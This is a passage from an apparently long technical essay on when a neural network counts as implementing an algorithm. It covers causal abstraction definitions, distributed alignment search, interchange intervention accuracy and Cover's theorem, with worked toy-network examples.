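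By the simple mapping account, the water also has the right internal states. Its state after two 5-cent coins and its state after one 10-cent coin both count as "holds 10 cents", and so on for every sequence. The water needs no added recorder, because each sequence of coins already leaves a different trace in it. Godfrey-Smith thinks any sufficiently complex system could be made to behave exactly like an intelligent agent in the same way, by changing the layer that connects it to its surroundings. The example shows that, once the behavior is right, claims about what goes on inside add nothing. It doesn't show that an untouched bucket sells drinks or thinks, because the useful behavior comes from the designer's lists. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith sums up the threat: a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or adds nothing to a description of behavior.

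He concludes that functionalists have to limit which physical states they can join with "or". This repair applies only to the map. It makes the criteria stricter, although functionalists had welcomed loose criteria because these let very different materials realize the same mind.

Godfrey-Smith also extended his argument to combinatorial automata, where he and Chalmers disagree about how many combinations of states have to work. Chalmers requires any physical state that counts as a value of one component to behave properly with any physical state that counts as a value of another. Godfrey-Smith considers this too strict for anything that ages, because one part of a brain in its childhood condition would have to work with the rest in old age. This objection is fair for brains but hardly applies to a trained neural network, whose weights stay the same between runs, so an experimenter can combine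 states from any two runs.

Schiller tries to turn naturalness into a test. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without disrupting the system's behavior or changing the device that reads its outputs. The bucket fails because swapped states would cause ripples that are on none of the designer's lists. The test restricts the map by considering further imagined runs, so it affects the domain as well. By Schiller's own account, however, it works only within one system, so it can't be used to decide when a silicon computer and one made of tin cans and string carry out the same computation. The recorder also seems to pass. If we swap the records 00 and 11, which both count as "even", the next 1 produces 001 or 111, which both count as "odd", so the output is 0 with or without the swap.

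### Content and context

Even perfectly natural groupings of physical states can fail to determine which algorithm a system implements. Curtis-Trudel describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the circuit computes AND. If we reverse the labels, it computes OR. The physical groups are the same in both cases, so no rule about groups can determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR.

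One reply is that the states of a genuine computer represent something, and that what they represent determines which labels are right. This is another restriction on the map. In the version Sprevak favors, limits on what physical features represent would also explain when the parts of a system count as independent. The usual objection is that this reply gets the order of explanation wrong. If what a state represents depends on somebody's beliefs or interests, cognitive science can't use computation to explain minds without already assuming them. Geiger and colleagues hold instead that what an internal state represents depends partly on which algorithm the system carries out, since the algorithm helps pick out the system's relevant parts. On that view, loose limits on maps would also produce too many claims about representation.

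In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel gives up the search for a general restriction. He is prepared to accept that every system carries out every algorithm under some labeling scheme. A scheme groups the system's physical states and assigns values to the groups, and a system carries out an algorithm only relative to a scheme. Once we fix the scheme, the claim that a system carries out a particular algorithm can be false. The context often gives us good reasons to choose one scheme over others. Engineers design digital circuits to have two stable voltages, one near 0 and one around 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group the states around those voltages. Neuroscientists can draw on what they know about the brain's structure, and they have reason to prefer a scheme that also predicts behavior in new situations.

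This answer asks people to choose a map for independent reasons and then keep to it, without restricting the domain or the map in general. Curtis-Trudel doubts that anyone can say much in general about which schemes to prefer, and he admits that researchers with different schemes may sometimes talk past each other. He also defends the fixed scheme too generously when he says that even Putnam's labeling of the rock lets us predict that A will follow B. We can make that prediction only for the minutes for which someone already knew what the rock would do.

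The answer also doesn't help Chalmers, who holds that whether something is conscious can't depend on an investigator's purposes. Scientists who study a network are in a better position, because they have purposes and can choose a scheme before they test it. They lose this advantage if they let a computer search for the map that gives the highest score, as DAS does. The map then has no support independent of its score, and only limits on the search can keep the result from being trivial.

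## Causal abstraction, 2017 to 2024: from fixed groupings to learned maps

DAS dates from 2023, but the definitions behind it are older. They arose from the practical question of when a scientist can replace a detailed causal model with a coarser one. Here the detailed model corresponds to the system and the coarse one to the algorithm.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, illustrate the problem with cholesterol. Doctors once regarded total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it made heart disease more likely in some experiments and less likely in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. Since raising the total has no definite effect, a causal model that contains only the total can't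 be right.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model an *exact transformation* of a detailed one if the two always agree about the effects of interventions. This is the consistency condition in its original form, with probabilities. The inputs may be random, so the condition compares distributions over states instead of single states:

τ(P_S(*i*)) = P_A(ω(*i*))

Here P_S(*i*) is the distribution over the system's states after the intervention *i*, and P_A is the corresponding distribution over the algorithm's states. The equation has to hold for every intervention the modeler allows.

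The definition puts two requirements on ω, the translation of interventions. First, every allowed intervention on the algorithm must correspond to at least one on the system, so that it can be carried out there. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one intervention on the system only adds to another, the same must be true of their translations. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for the sum of X₁ and X₂, and X₁ is normally 1. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step adds to the first on the system, but its translation sets the sum to 0, which contradicts the earlier setting of 1. The order requirement therefore excludes this translation, even though all the distributions match.

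Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common simplifications can be exact: leaving out variables, averaging many small variables into a few large ones, and describing only the state in which a changing process settles. But they warn that each proof depends on the list of interventions. The averaging proof, for instance, covers only interventions that set all the variables of one kind together, and it would fail if the list also included setting them one by one.

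### A series of stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the definition of exact transformation requires little when few interventions are allowed. If no interventions are allowed and each model has a single input that occurs with probability 1, any two causal models are exact transformations of each other, however different they are. Only one state of each model ever occurs, so τ can send every state of the first model to the one that occurs in the second, and another map can do the same in reverse. The equation then holds in both directions. As with Putnam's rock, the comparison covers a single run, and the map is made to fit it.

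Their first repair, *uniform transformation*, requires a match for every distribution over the system's inputs. For the deterministic models in this literature, this means translating each input of the system into an input of the algorithm so that the system and the algorithm agree on every input. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) instead avoids the problem with a framework whose consistency condition doesn't depend on the choice of probabilities.

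Even when all inputs are covered, ω can match two models that have different causal structures. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp in one model, while the switch and the lamp are unconnected in the other. In the first model we may set only the switch. In the second we may only set both at once, and always to the same value. If ω translates "set the switch to on" as "set both to on", the models agree after every allowed intervention, and each is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switch affects the lamp only in the first.

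A different trick makes the algorithm more detailed than the system. The algorithm is a copy of the system with one extra variable, which changes nothing when it is 1 and causes arbitrary behavior when it is 0. If τ always sets this variable to 1, the arbitrary behavior never matters, and the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the system.

Beckers and Halpern exclude both cases with *τ-abstraction*. Every state of the algorithm must be the translation of some state of the system, which rules out the extra variable. The modeler no longer chooses ω, because τ determines it. An intervention on the system translates to an intervention on the algorithm only if τ maps the states compatible with the first to exactly the states compatible with the second. In the lamp example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so "set the switch to on" must mean the same in both models, which reveals the mismatch.

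A modeler can still leave awkward interventions off the list. A *strong* abstraction removes this freedom too, because it must cover every possible intervention on the algorithm and every intervention on the system that has a translation. This requirement can be too strict. Suppose we describe a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, velocity and height. Setting only the mass rules out no pair of energies, since some velocity and height could still produce any pair, so by the rule it translates to doing nothing. But if we double the mass and keep the velocity and height the same, both energies double. The energies are therefore not a strong abstraction, although they are a τ-abstraction if we only allow interventions that set all three quantities together.

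Overlap causes a similar problem. Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 pixels is described by the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half must have at least 2,500 black ones, so setting the first number to 5,000 limits the second. *Constructive* abstraction, the last definition in the series, is a strong abstraction that also requires a separate group of system variables for each algorithm variable. Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful in practice.

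They also conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, describe exceptions in which the concepts of interest don't correspond to separate groups of variables. They add that this is generally the case in neural networks, where a concept may correspond to a direction in state space.

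### Why groups of neurons were not enough

Until 2023, researchers who tested networks for constructive abstraction looked for a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm. With two variables and a layer of 16 neurons, there are 3¹⁶ possible groupings, or about 43 million, because each neuron can belong to the first variable, the second or neither.

Even a complete search can miss the right answer, because one neuron may take part in representing several things at once. Paul Smolensky and other researchers had argued this in the 1980s. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrated the problem with an earlier version of the tilted network for AND. In this version the rotation goes in the opposite direction. For input bits *p* and *q*, the middle units are

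h₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*, h₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

and the network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs.

The algorithm copies *p* and *q* into two variables and then combines them. To test whether h₁ corresponds to the copy of *p*, we use the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). The algorithm takes *p* = 1 from the source and *q* = 1 from the base, so it outputs yes. If we copy h₁ from the source run into the base run, the network outputs no.

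We can instead rotate the state first:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

The base state becomes (0, 1) and the source state (1, 1), so each bit has its own coordinate again. We copy y₁ from the source, which gives (1, 1), and rotate back:

| State of the middle layer | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | no |
| Source 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |
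| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | no |
| Base with y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |

Here the result is the same as the source state, but the method doesn't simply copy the source. With the source 1, 0, swapping y₁ also gives yes, although the base and the source both give no.

The test is also less sensitive than it appears from this example, because swapping h₁ directly gives the wrong answer for only this one of the 16 combinations of base and source. The wrong match therefore has an IIA of 15/16, or about 94%, compared with 100% for the rotated match.

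### Distributed and input-restricted abstraction

To allow for tilted representations, researchers had to loosen constructive abstraction, the last definition in Beckers and Halpern's series. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the looser notion *distributed abstraction*. It requires constructive abstraction to hold after an alignment map has re-described the network. The map consists of one invertible function for each layer, which turns the layer's neurons into an equal number of new variables. Some of these variables may have no counterpart in the algorithm.

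The map can't mix information from different layers. It is also fixed at both ends of the network, where each input must map to itself and the output must map to the network's most probable answer.

Strong abstraction would require checking every possible intervention, which is rarely practical. Researchers therefore use only interchange interventions, which Sutter and colleagues call *input-restricted* because their values come from real inputs. The source run may itself contain such interventions. An algorithm that passes all these tests is an *input-restricted distributed abstraction* of the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as the notion researchers typically use.

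### Distributed alignment search, step by step

For the tilted network, we could work out the right rotation by hand. In a trained network nobody knows it in advance, so DAS learns it from examples. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates to assign to each algorithm variable. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation R and repeats these steps:

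1. Draw a base input and one source input for each variable to be swapped.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with those variables set to their values on the sources, and record its answer, *y**.
3. Run the network on the same inputs and record the state of the chosen layer each time.
4. Apply R to every recorded state.
5. In the rotated base state, replace the coordinates assigned to each variable with those from its source.
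6. Apply the inverse of R, put the resulting state back into the base run, and let the network finish.
7. Compare the network's answer with *y**, and adjust R slightly to make *y** more probable.

With one source, steps 4 to 6 turn the base state *h*(*b*) into

*h*′ = R⁻¹(P₀R*h*(*b*) + P₁R*h*(*s*))

where P₁ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps all the others. The base therefore retains everything that the hypothesis doesn't assign to the swapped variable.

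The adjustment in step 7 uses gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It reduces the loss

L(R) = −Σ log *p*_R(*y** | *b*, *s*)

in which *p*_R is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer after the swap, and the sum runs over the sampled bases and sources. A swap after which the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Only R changes, while the weights of the network stay fixed.

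In DAS, a low loss counts as sufficient evidence that a suitable translation exists from the coordinates to values of the algorithm's variables. The method doesn't check how the coordinates translate.

### The first results

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that they had trained on the "same or different" task, with lists of random numbers as the objects. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both equalities before it combines them, another computes only the first equality as a separate step, and the third just copies the first object and leaves the rest to the final step. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable, the IIA was:

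| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Copy of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is 50%. For the algorithm with both equalities, a search over groups of neighboring neurons in the first layer reached 60%, and the grouping of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The DAS figures are the best of three searches, measured on training data, so they are better evidence that a fitting rotation exists than that a search will reliably find it.

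The coordinates for "the first pair is equal" might have held the two objects themselves. To test this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside these coordinates to look for a part that held only the first object. The second rotation scored 51%, so the representation of equality did not split into separate objects, at least not by rotation.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model tested on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but if both sentences contain a "not", the second implies the first instead. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS reached an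 IIA of 100% in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, using 256 of the layer's 768 coordinates for each variable.

But the coordinates for "the first word implies the second" could be split into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the layer held the two words but did not represent the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so the original test could not detect the difference. IIA could therefore be perfect even if BERT compared the words only later. A rival algorithm with a single variable for the identity of the first word also reached 96% IIA in the same layer.

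They also applied DAS to untrained networks, which performed the equality task at chance level. The search couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains many accidental structures that the search can use. Geiger and colleagues took the result as evidence that DAS can't construct new behavior from random structure. That is a fair reading of the small networks, but in the large ones even a search limited to rotations could find a match, although the network had learned nothing.

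Later in 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* made the method easier to use on the language model Alpaca. In the original version, researchers had to repeat the search with different numbers of coordinates for each variable. The new version, Boundless DAS, learns these numbers along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its value comes from the source.

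### Three views of how networks encode information

Whether a rotation is the right kind of map depends on how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses, each of which justifies a different class of alignment maps:

| Hypothesis | Where a network stores a concept | Permitted maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privileged basis | In particular neurons | The identity: researchers can only choose which neurons to group |
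| Linear representation | In a linear subspace, such as a direction in the space of states | Orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or mirror the space |
| Non-linear representation | In any part of the state that an invertible function can isolate | Any invertible function |

There is some evidence for each hypothesis. Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model can have a recognizable meaning, as the privileged-basis hypothesis suggests. The linear hypothesis has guided a large body of work, including methods that erase a concept from a network by removing a subspace. But some simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, distinguish the items by magnitude rather than direction, so no rotation can separate them.

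Sutter and colleagues use reversible networks to search among non-linear maps. A reversible network splits the state into two halves and repeatedly adds a function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original state. Adding layers makes the map more flexible and keeps it invertible.

DAS originally used rotations, largely for convenience. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues noted that it would also work with invertible, differentiable non-linear maps, but that these are harder to implement efficiently. Later papers, such as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), define DAS with a general invertible function.

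In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger and colleagues leave linearity out of the theory because requiring it might rule out structures that networks really have. They prefer to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But experiments can refute a hypothesis only if a wrong algorithm can fail the test, and Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every algorithm for the network's task passes once all invertible maps are allowed.

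## One input or a few: how a narrow domain lets a wrong algorithm pass

A wrong algorithm can pass even under strict limits on maps if the comparison covers too few inputs. In the extreme case there is only one input, *b*, which has to serve as both base and source. The formula for a swap in DAS then becomes

*h*′ = R⁻¹(P₀R*h*(*b*) + P₁R*h*(*b*)) = R⁻¹R*h*(*b*) = *h*(*b*)

because P₀ and P₁ together keep every coordinate. The swap puts back the state that was already there, so the network gives its usual answer. The same happens in any layer, with any invertible map in place of R, and with any number of variables swapped at once. In the algorithm, the intervention sets a variable to the value it already has, so the algorithm gives its usual answer too. The IIA is 100% if the two answers agree and 0% if they don't.

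On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the hand-built network for the "same or different" task correctly answers no. An algorithm that answers no whenever *d* is 0 scores 100% on this one input. So does an algorithm that ignores the input, checks whether 91 is prime, and answers no because it isn't. We can match either algorithm's variables to any units in the network, much as Putnam could with the single run of his rock.

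### Settings that no input produces

This result depends on taking the swapped values from the domain. If we may also set units to other values, even one input can tell us something. Keep the input 1, 1, 1, 0, but set the two pairs of units in the first layer by hand:

| h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | B₁, B₂ | Network | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no | no |
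| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | yes |

The algorithm that uses only *d* now fails. If we match its one variable to h₃ and h₄, it predicts that changing h₁ and h₂ makes no difference, but the answer changes.

The rival algorithm, which compares *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, still passes. On this input its comparisons give 1 and 0, the same values as B₁ and B₂, and it combines them in the same way. Setting units by hand tests only how the network uses these values. To test how the network computes them, we have to change the input. Half of the 65,536 functions from four bits to one bit give 1 on the input 1, 1, 1, 0, and any of them could replace the first comparison without changing the table.

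Setting variables freely also requires handwritten translation rules, since the single input shows only that (0, 0) stands for B₁ = 1. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat abstraction based on interchange interventions separately from constructive abstraction, and describe interchange interventions as weaker than ones that can set a variable to any value.

A claim about an algorithm should therefore come with both the input domain and the set of interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) includes both in its measure of error. In the notation used for exact transformations, the error for one environment ρ and one intervention *i* is

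*e*(ρ, *i*) = D(τ(P_S(ρ, *i*)), P_A(ρ, ω(*i*)))

An environment is a distribution over the two models' external inputs, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. A total error of zero applies to the stated sets of environments and interventions, and doesn't imply zero error for any others.

### What a few inputs leave open

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign yes or no to the sixteen inputs. Each input on which we require a particular answer halves the number that remain:

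| Inputs checked | Functions that agree on all of them |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 256 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 |

Interchange interventions don't necessarily reduce these numbers. Each of the 16,384 functions that give the right answers on two chosen inputs can be written as an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which holds the finished answer. If this variable is matched to the whole first layer of the network, every swap replaces the base run with the source run from that layer on, so the network gives its answer for the source, as the algorithm predicts. All 16,384 algorithms therefore score 100% on the two chosen inputs, but only one is right on all of the other fourteen.

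A more detailed hypothesis is easier to refute. If we match the finished answer to h₁ and h₂ alone, the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0 are enough to refute that hypothesis, because both have the answer no, but swapping the values of h₁ and h₂ between them produces a yes.

Claims about where a network does its work have the same problem. A *circuit* is a part of a network that still gives the right answers when we switch off the rest. The hand-built network has eight hidden units, so there are 256 possible selections. If switching off a unit means setting it to zero, the number of selections that work is:

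| Inputs | Circuits that answer all of them correctly |
| --- | --- |
| All sixteen | 4 |
| The eight in which *c* = *d* | 32 |
| Only 0, 0, 0, 0 | 256 |

On the full domain, a circuit needs h₁ to h₄, k₁ and k₂, while k₃ and k₄ are optional. On the eight inputs where *c* equals *d*, h₁, h₂ and k₁ are enough, and the other five units are optional. These three units only check whether *a* and *b* differ, so someone who saw only those inputs might conclude that the network does nothing else. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, every unit is zero, so even a circuit with no units works.

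Four circuits remain when we use every input, so a complete domain doesn't guarantee a unique answer or show where a variable is located. Swapping the input bits *a* and *b* always has the same effect on the output as swapping h₁ and h₂, so B₁ fits in either place, just as the two words in BERT could be mistaken for the relation between them.

### Two inputs that are always equal

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a simple example of the error. Its system has two input bits, X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. X₂ and the remaining variable, X₄, have no effect on the output. Suppose only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

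The algorithm is a chain of three variables, in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. We would naturally match Y₁ to X₁. The post matches it to X₂ instead, and matches Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅:

| Input | Intervention | System (X₂, X₃, X₅) | Algorithm (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | set Y₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
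| 1, 1 | set Y₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows agree, so the algorithm counts as a valid abstraction on the two permitted inputs, even though the match makes X₂ the cause of the output. The last row shows the result when the inputs differ. According to the post, the definition in *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues has the same problem.

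We could expose the mistake by changing X₂ alone, but that would create an input outside the domain. The post adds that anyone uncomfortable with this restriction can treat X₁ and X₂ as a single variable. If that variable's only values are (0, 0) and (1, 1), no intervention can change one bit without changing the other.

The stricter *mechanism-level* abstraction that Lorenz and Tull propose might help. It requires each function in the algorithm to correspond to a particular arrangement of functions in the system. If Y₁ corresponds to X₂ alone, the match should fail, because no part of the system computes X₃ from X₂. But if the two inputs form one variable, the system does compute X₃ from that variable, and the wrong match passes again on the restricted domain.

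One reader of the post replied that the abstraction only needs an explicit condition, "X₁ = X₂". Trained models often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive, although an adversary can easily construct exceptions. We want to explain the models' typical behavior, so we should allow explanations that hold only on a narrow domain, as long as we state that domain.

The post's author accepted that the condition makes the predictions correct but denied that it makes the algorithm a good explanation of the mechanism. If we discover that a network adds its two inputs, for instance, we can predict its answer for pairs we have never tried. An explanation that names the wrong input doesn't let us do this.

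Both are right about part of the claim. With the condition attached, we can use the algorithm to predict the output from X₂, and we can correctly say that changing X₃ changes the output. We can't conclude that X₂ produces the output, because that is a claim about what happens when X₂ changes while X₁ stays the same, and the condition rules out that change.

According to another comment, every finite domain has a similar weakness. Suppose an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a system on *n* inputs. We can number the inputs from 1 to *n*, include each number as an extra part of its input, and build a second system that works like the first when the number is at most *n* but adds 1 to every result when the number is larger. The algorithm still fits the second system on the original *n* inputs but fails on input *n* + 1. We can't tell which of the two systems we have by testing only the first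 *n* inputs.

The author agreed and wasn't surprised, since any prediction about untested inputs needs some assumption about how the system behaves on them. The author added that researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. But the commenter's example differs from the puzzle. In the example, the algorithm may correctly describe what the second system does on the original inputs, because that system really does behave differently on others. In the puzzle, the system works the same way on every input, so the algorithm is wrong about it even on the tested inputs.

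### How many inputs a linear map can fit

The number of inputs needed for a serious test depends on how flexible the map is. For linear maps, part of the answer comes from a theorem about dividing points into two groups. The theorem is usually cited from a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, but he had already proved it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), where he noted that several others had proved versions of it.

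Suppose each of *N* inputs puts a layer into a different state, and we label each input yes or no. The label might be the value of a variable in some algorithm. Each state is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A linear map can read the label if a flat surface (a line, in two dimensions) separates the points labeled yes from those labeled no.

The theorem first counts the surfaces that pass through the origin. If *N* points in *D* dimensions are in *general position*, which means that any *D* or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of labelings that such a surface can separate is

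C(*N*, *D*) = 2 [ (*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *D*−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Take a labeling of the old points that some surface separates. If one of the separating surfaces can pass exactly through the new point, we can tilt it slightly either way, so the new point can have either label. Otherwise the new point can have only one. Requiring the surface to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so the first case occurs C(*N*, *D*−1) times. Hence

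C(*N*+1, *D*) = C(*N*, *D*) + C(*N*, *D*−1)

and repeated use of this rule gives the sum. When *N* is no larger than *D*, the sum in brackets is 2^(*N*−1), so the count is 2^*N*, which is every possible labeling.

Surfaces in a layer of *d* units don't have to pass through the origin. We can allow for this by adding a coordinate that is always 1, which means using *D* = *d* + 1 in the formula. A linear map can therefore read any labeling of *d* + 1 points in general position. For two units, the numbers are:

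| Points | Possible labelings | Labelings a line can separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 |

If the four points are the corners of a square, each representing a pair of bits, the two labelings that no line can separate are "the bits are equal" and "the bits are different". If we leave out any one corner, a line can separate those too. A researcher who never tested the input 1, 1 could then find equality in a layer that only holds the two bits.

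Each BERT layer has 768 coordinates, so a linear classifier can read any labeling of 769 suitable inputs. The share of readable labelings falls to one half at 1,538 inputs. Cover shows that in high dimensions, nearly all labelings are readable slightly below that number and almost none are slightly above it. He therefore describes the capacity of a linear classifier as two patterns per adjustable weight.

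Real states may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that a linear map can then read fewer labelings, and that the exact number is harder to calculate. The sixteen inputs of the "same or different" task are not in general position, because many of them lie on the same flat surface. The formula gives 3,882 of the 65,536 possible labelings for sixteen points in four dimensions, so the number for these inputs is smaller than that.

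Cover's count also applies to curved surfaces if we compute additional quantities from the state and then apply a linear map to them. As *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) also explains, every labeling is readable if there are at least as many quantities as inputs and the resulting points are in general position. With two bits *p* and *q*, adding the product *pq* makes all 16 labelings of the four corners readable, including equality, since *p* + *q* − 2*pq* is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. For a layer of 768 units, quadratic surfaces have 296,065 adjustable weights and can fit any labeling of that many suitable inputs, compared with 769 for flat surfaces.

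A domain large enough to test a linear map can therefore be far too small to test a more flexible one. Sutter and colleagues consider arbitrarily powerful maps, for which no fixed number of inputs is enough to keep a wrong algorithm from passing.

Cover also asks when the labels of the old inputs determine the label of a new one. The new input is *ambiguous* if some surface that fits all the old labels puts it on the yes side and another puts it on the no side. If every readable labeling of *N* old inputs is equally likely, the new input is ambiguous with probability C(*N*, *d*)/C(*N*, *d*+1). With two units, this is 8/14, or 57%, after four inputs, and 20/92, or 22%, after ten. In a large layer, nearly every new input is ambiguous until there are about twice as many old inputs as units, and about half are ambiguous when there are three times as many. Cover warns that these figures assume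 random labels, while real categories often form clusters. Still, they show why a map's success on new inputs is better evidence than its success on the inputs used to fit it.

### Reading a label and steering the output

Cover's theorem concerns reading a label from a state. Passing an interchange intervention test requires more, because the rest of the network must respond as the algorithm predicts after we change the part of the state that carries the label.

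The hand-built network shows the difference if we restrict the domain to five inputs: all zeros and the four inputs with a single 1. On these inputs, the states of h₁ to h₄ happen to equal the four input bits. These five states are in general position in four dimensions, so a linear map can read any of their 32 possible labelings. Two of these labelings are the rival algorithm's verdicts, which the same units can't hold when we use all sixteen inputs. The first verdict, whether *a* equals *c*, is 1 if h₁ + h₃ is 0, and the second, whether *b* equals *d*, is 1 if h₂ + h₄ is 0.

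Now match the first verdict to h₁ and h₃, match the second to h₂ and h₄, and swap the first verdict. In four of the 25 combinations of base and source, both verdicts should end up at 0, so the rival predicts a yes:

| Source of the first verdict | Base | h₁ to h₄ after the swap | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | yes |
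| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no |

The network gives the wrong answer in two of the four. It gives the predicted answer in 23 of the 25 combinations overall, so the IIA is 92%. We can read both verdicts without error from the five original states, but the two failures involve states that no input produces, and we can't infer from those readings how the later layers will respond to such states. The score is still high because most of the combinations don't require the two verdicts to interact in the way that distinguishes the rival from the network.

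### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Because a single average doesn't show where the failures are, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examine pairs of inputs separately in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They call two inputs *interchange-consistent* if swaps between them give the predicted output in both directions, for every variable in the algorithm. They draw a graph with a dot for each input and a line between each consistent pair. A *clique* is a set of inputs in which every pair is connected by a line, so the IIA on it is 100%.

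The rival algorithm had an IIA of 50% on all sixteen inputs, with its verdicts matched to h₁, h₂ and to h₃, h₄. The graph splits into two cliques of eight inputs, one with *b* = *c*, where the rival already scored 100%, and one with *b* ≠ *c*. A swap succeeds exactly when both inputs are in the same clique, so the successes are not random.

The rival algorithm passes on the inputs where *b* = *c*, and it also passes on the inputs where *b* ≠ *c*. Together these two domains cover every input, yet the algorithm describes the network incorrectly. When *b* ≠ *c*, both of the rival's verdicts are the reverse of the network's, and comparing two reversed verdicts gives the same answer as comparing the originals. The error appears only when we combine a reversed verdict with one that isn't reversed. So besides stating each domain on which a claim holds, we need to know what happens when the base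 comes from one domain and the source from another.

For trained networks, Li and colleagues use a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs on which the network answers correctly.
2. Use DAS or a similar method to match a variable of the algorithm to part of the network.
3. Draw the graph and search for a large group of inputs in which nearly all pairs are consistent. Such a group is a *bucket*.
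4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest clique in a graph is generally too slow, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines and adds others one at a time. It accepts a group if at least 98% of its pairs are consistent. If it required all of them to be, a few failed swaps could break up an otherwise good group and leave only trivially small ones.

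They first tried this on a version of the language model GPT-2 small, which they had trained to evaluate the formula

*o*₅ = (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃

where *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ are simple comparisons between symbols, each true half the time. The model learned only from inputs and answers, and it was right on 99.7% of the test examples. At one position in layer 7, DAS found a match for the final answer *o*₅ with an IIA of about 78%.

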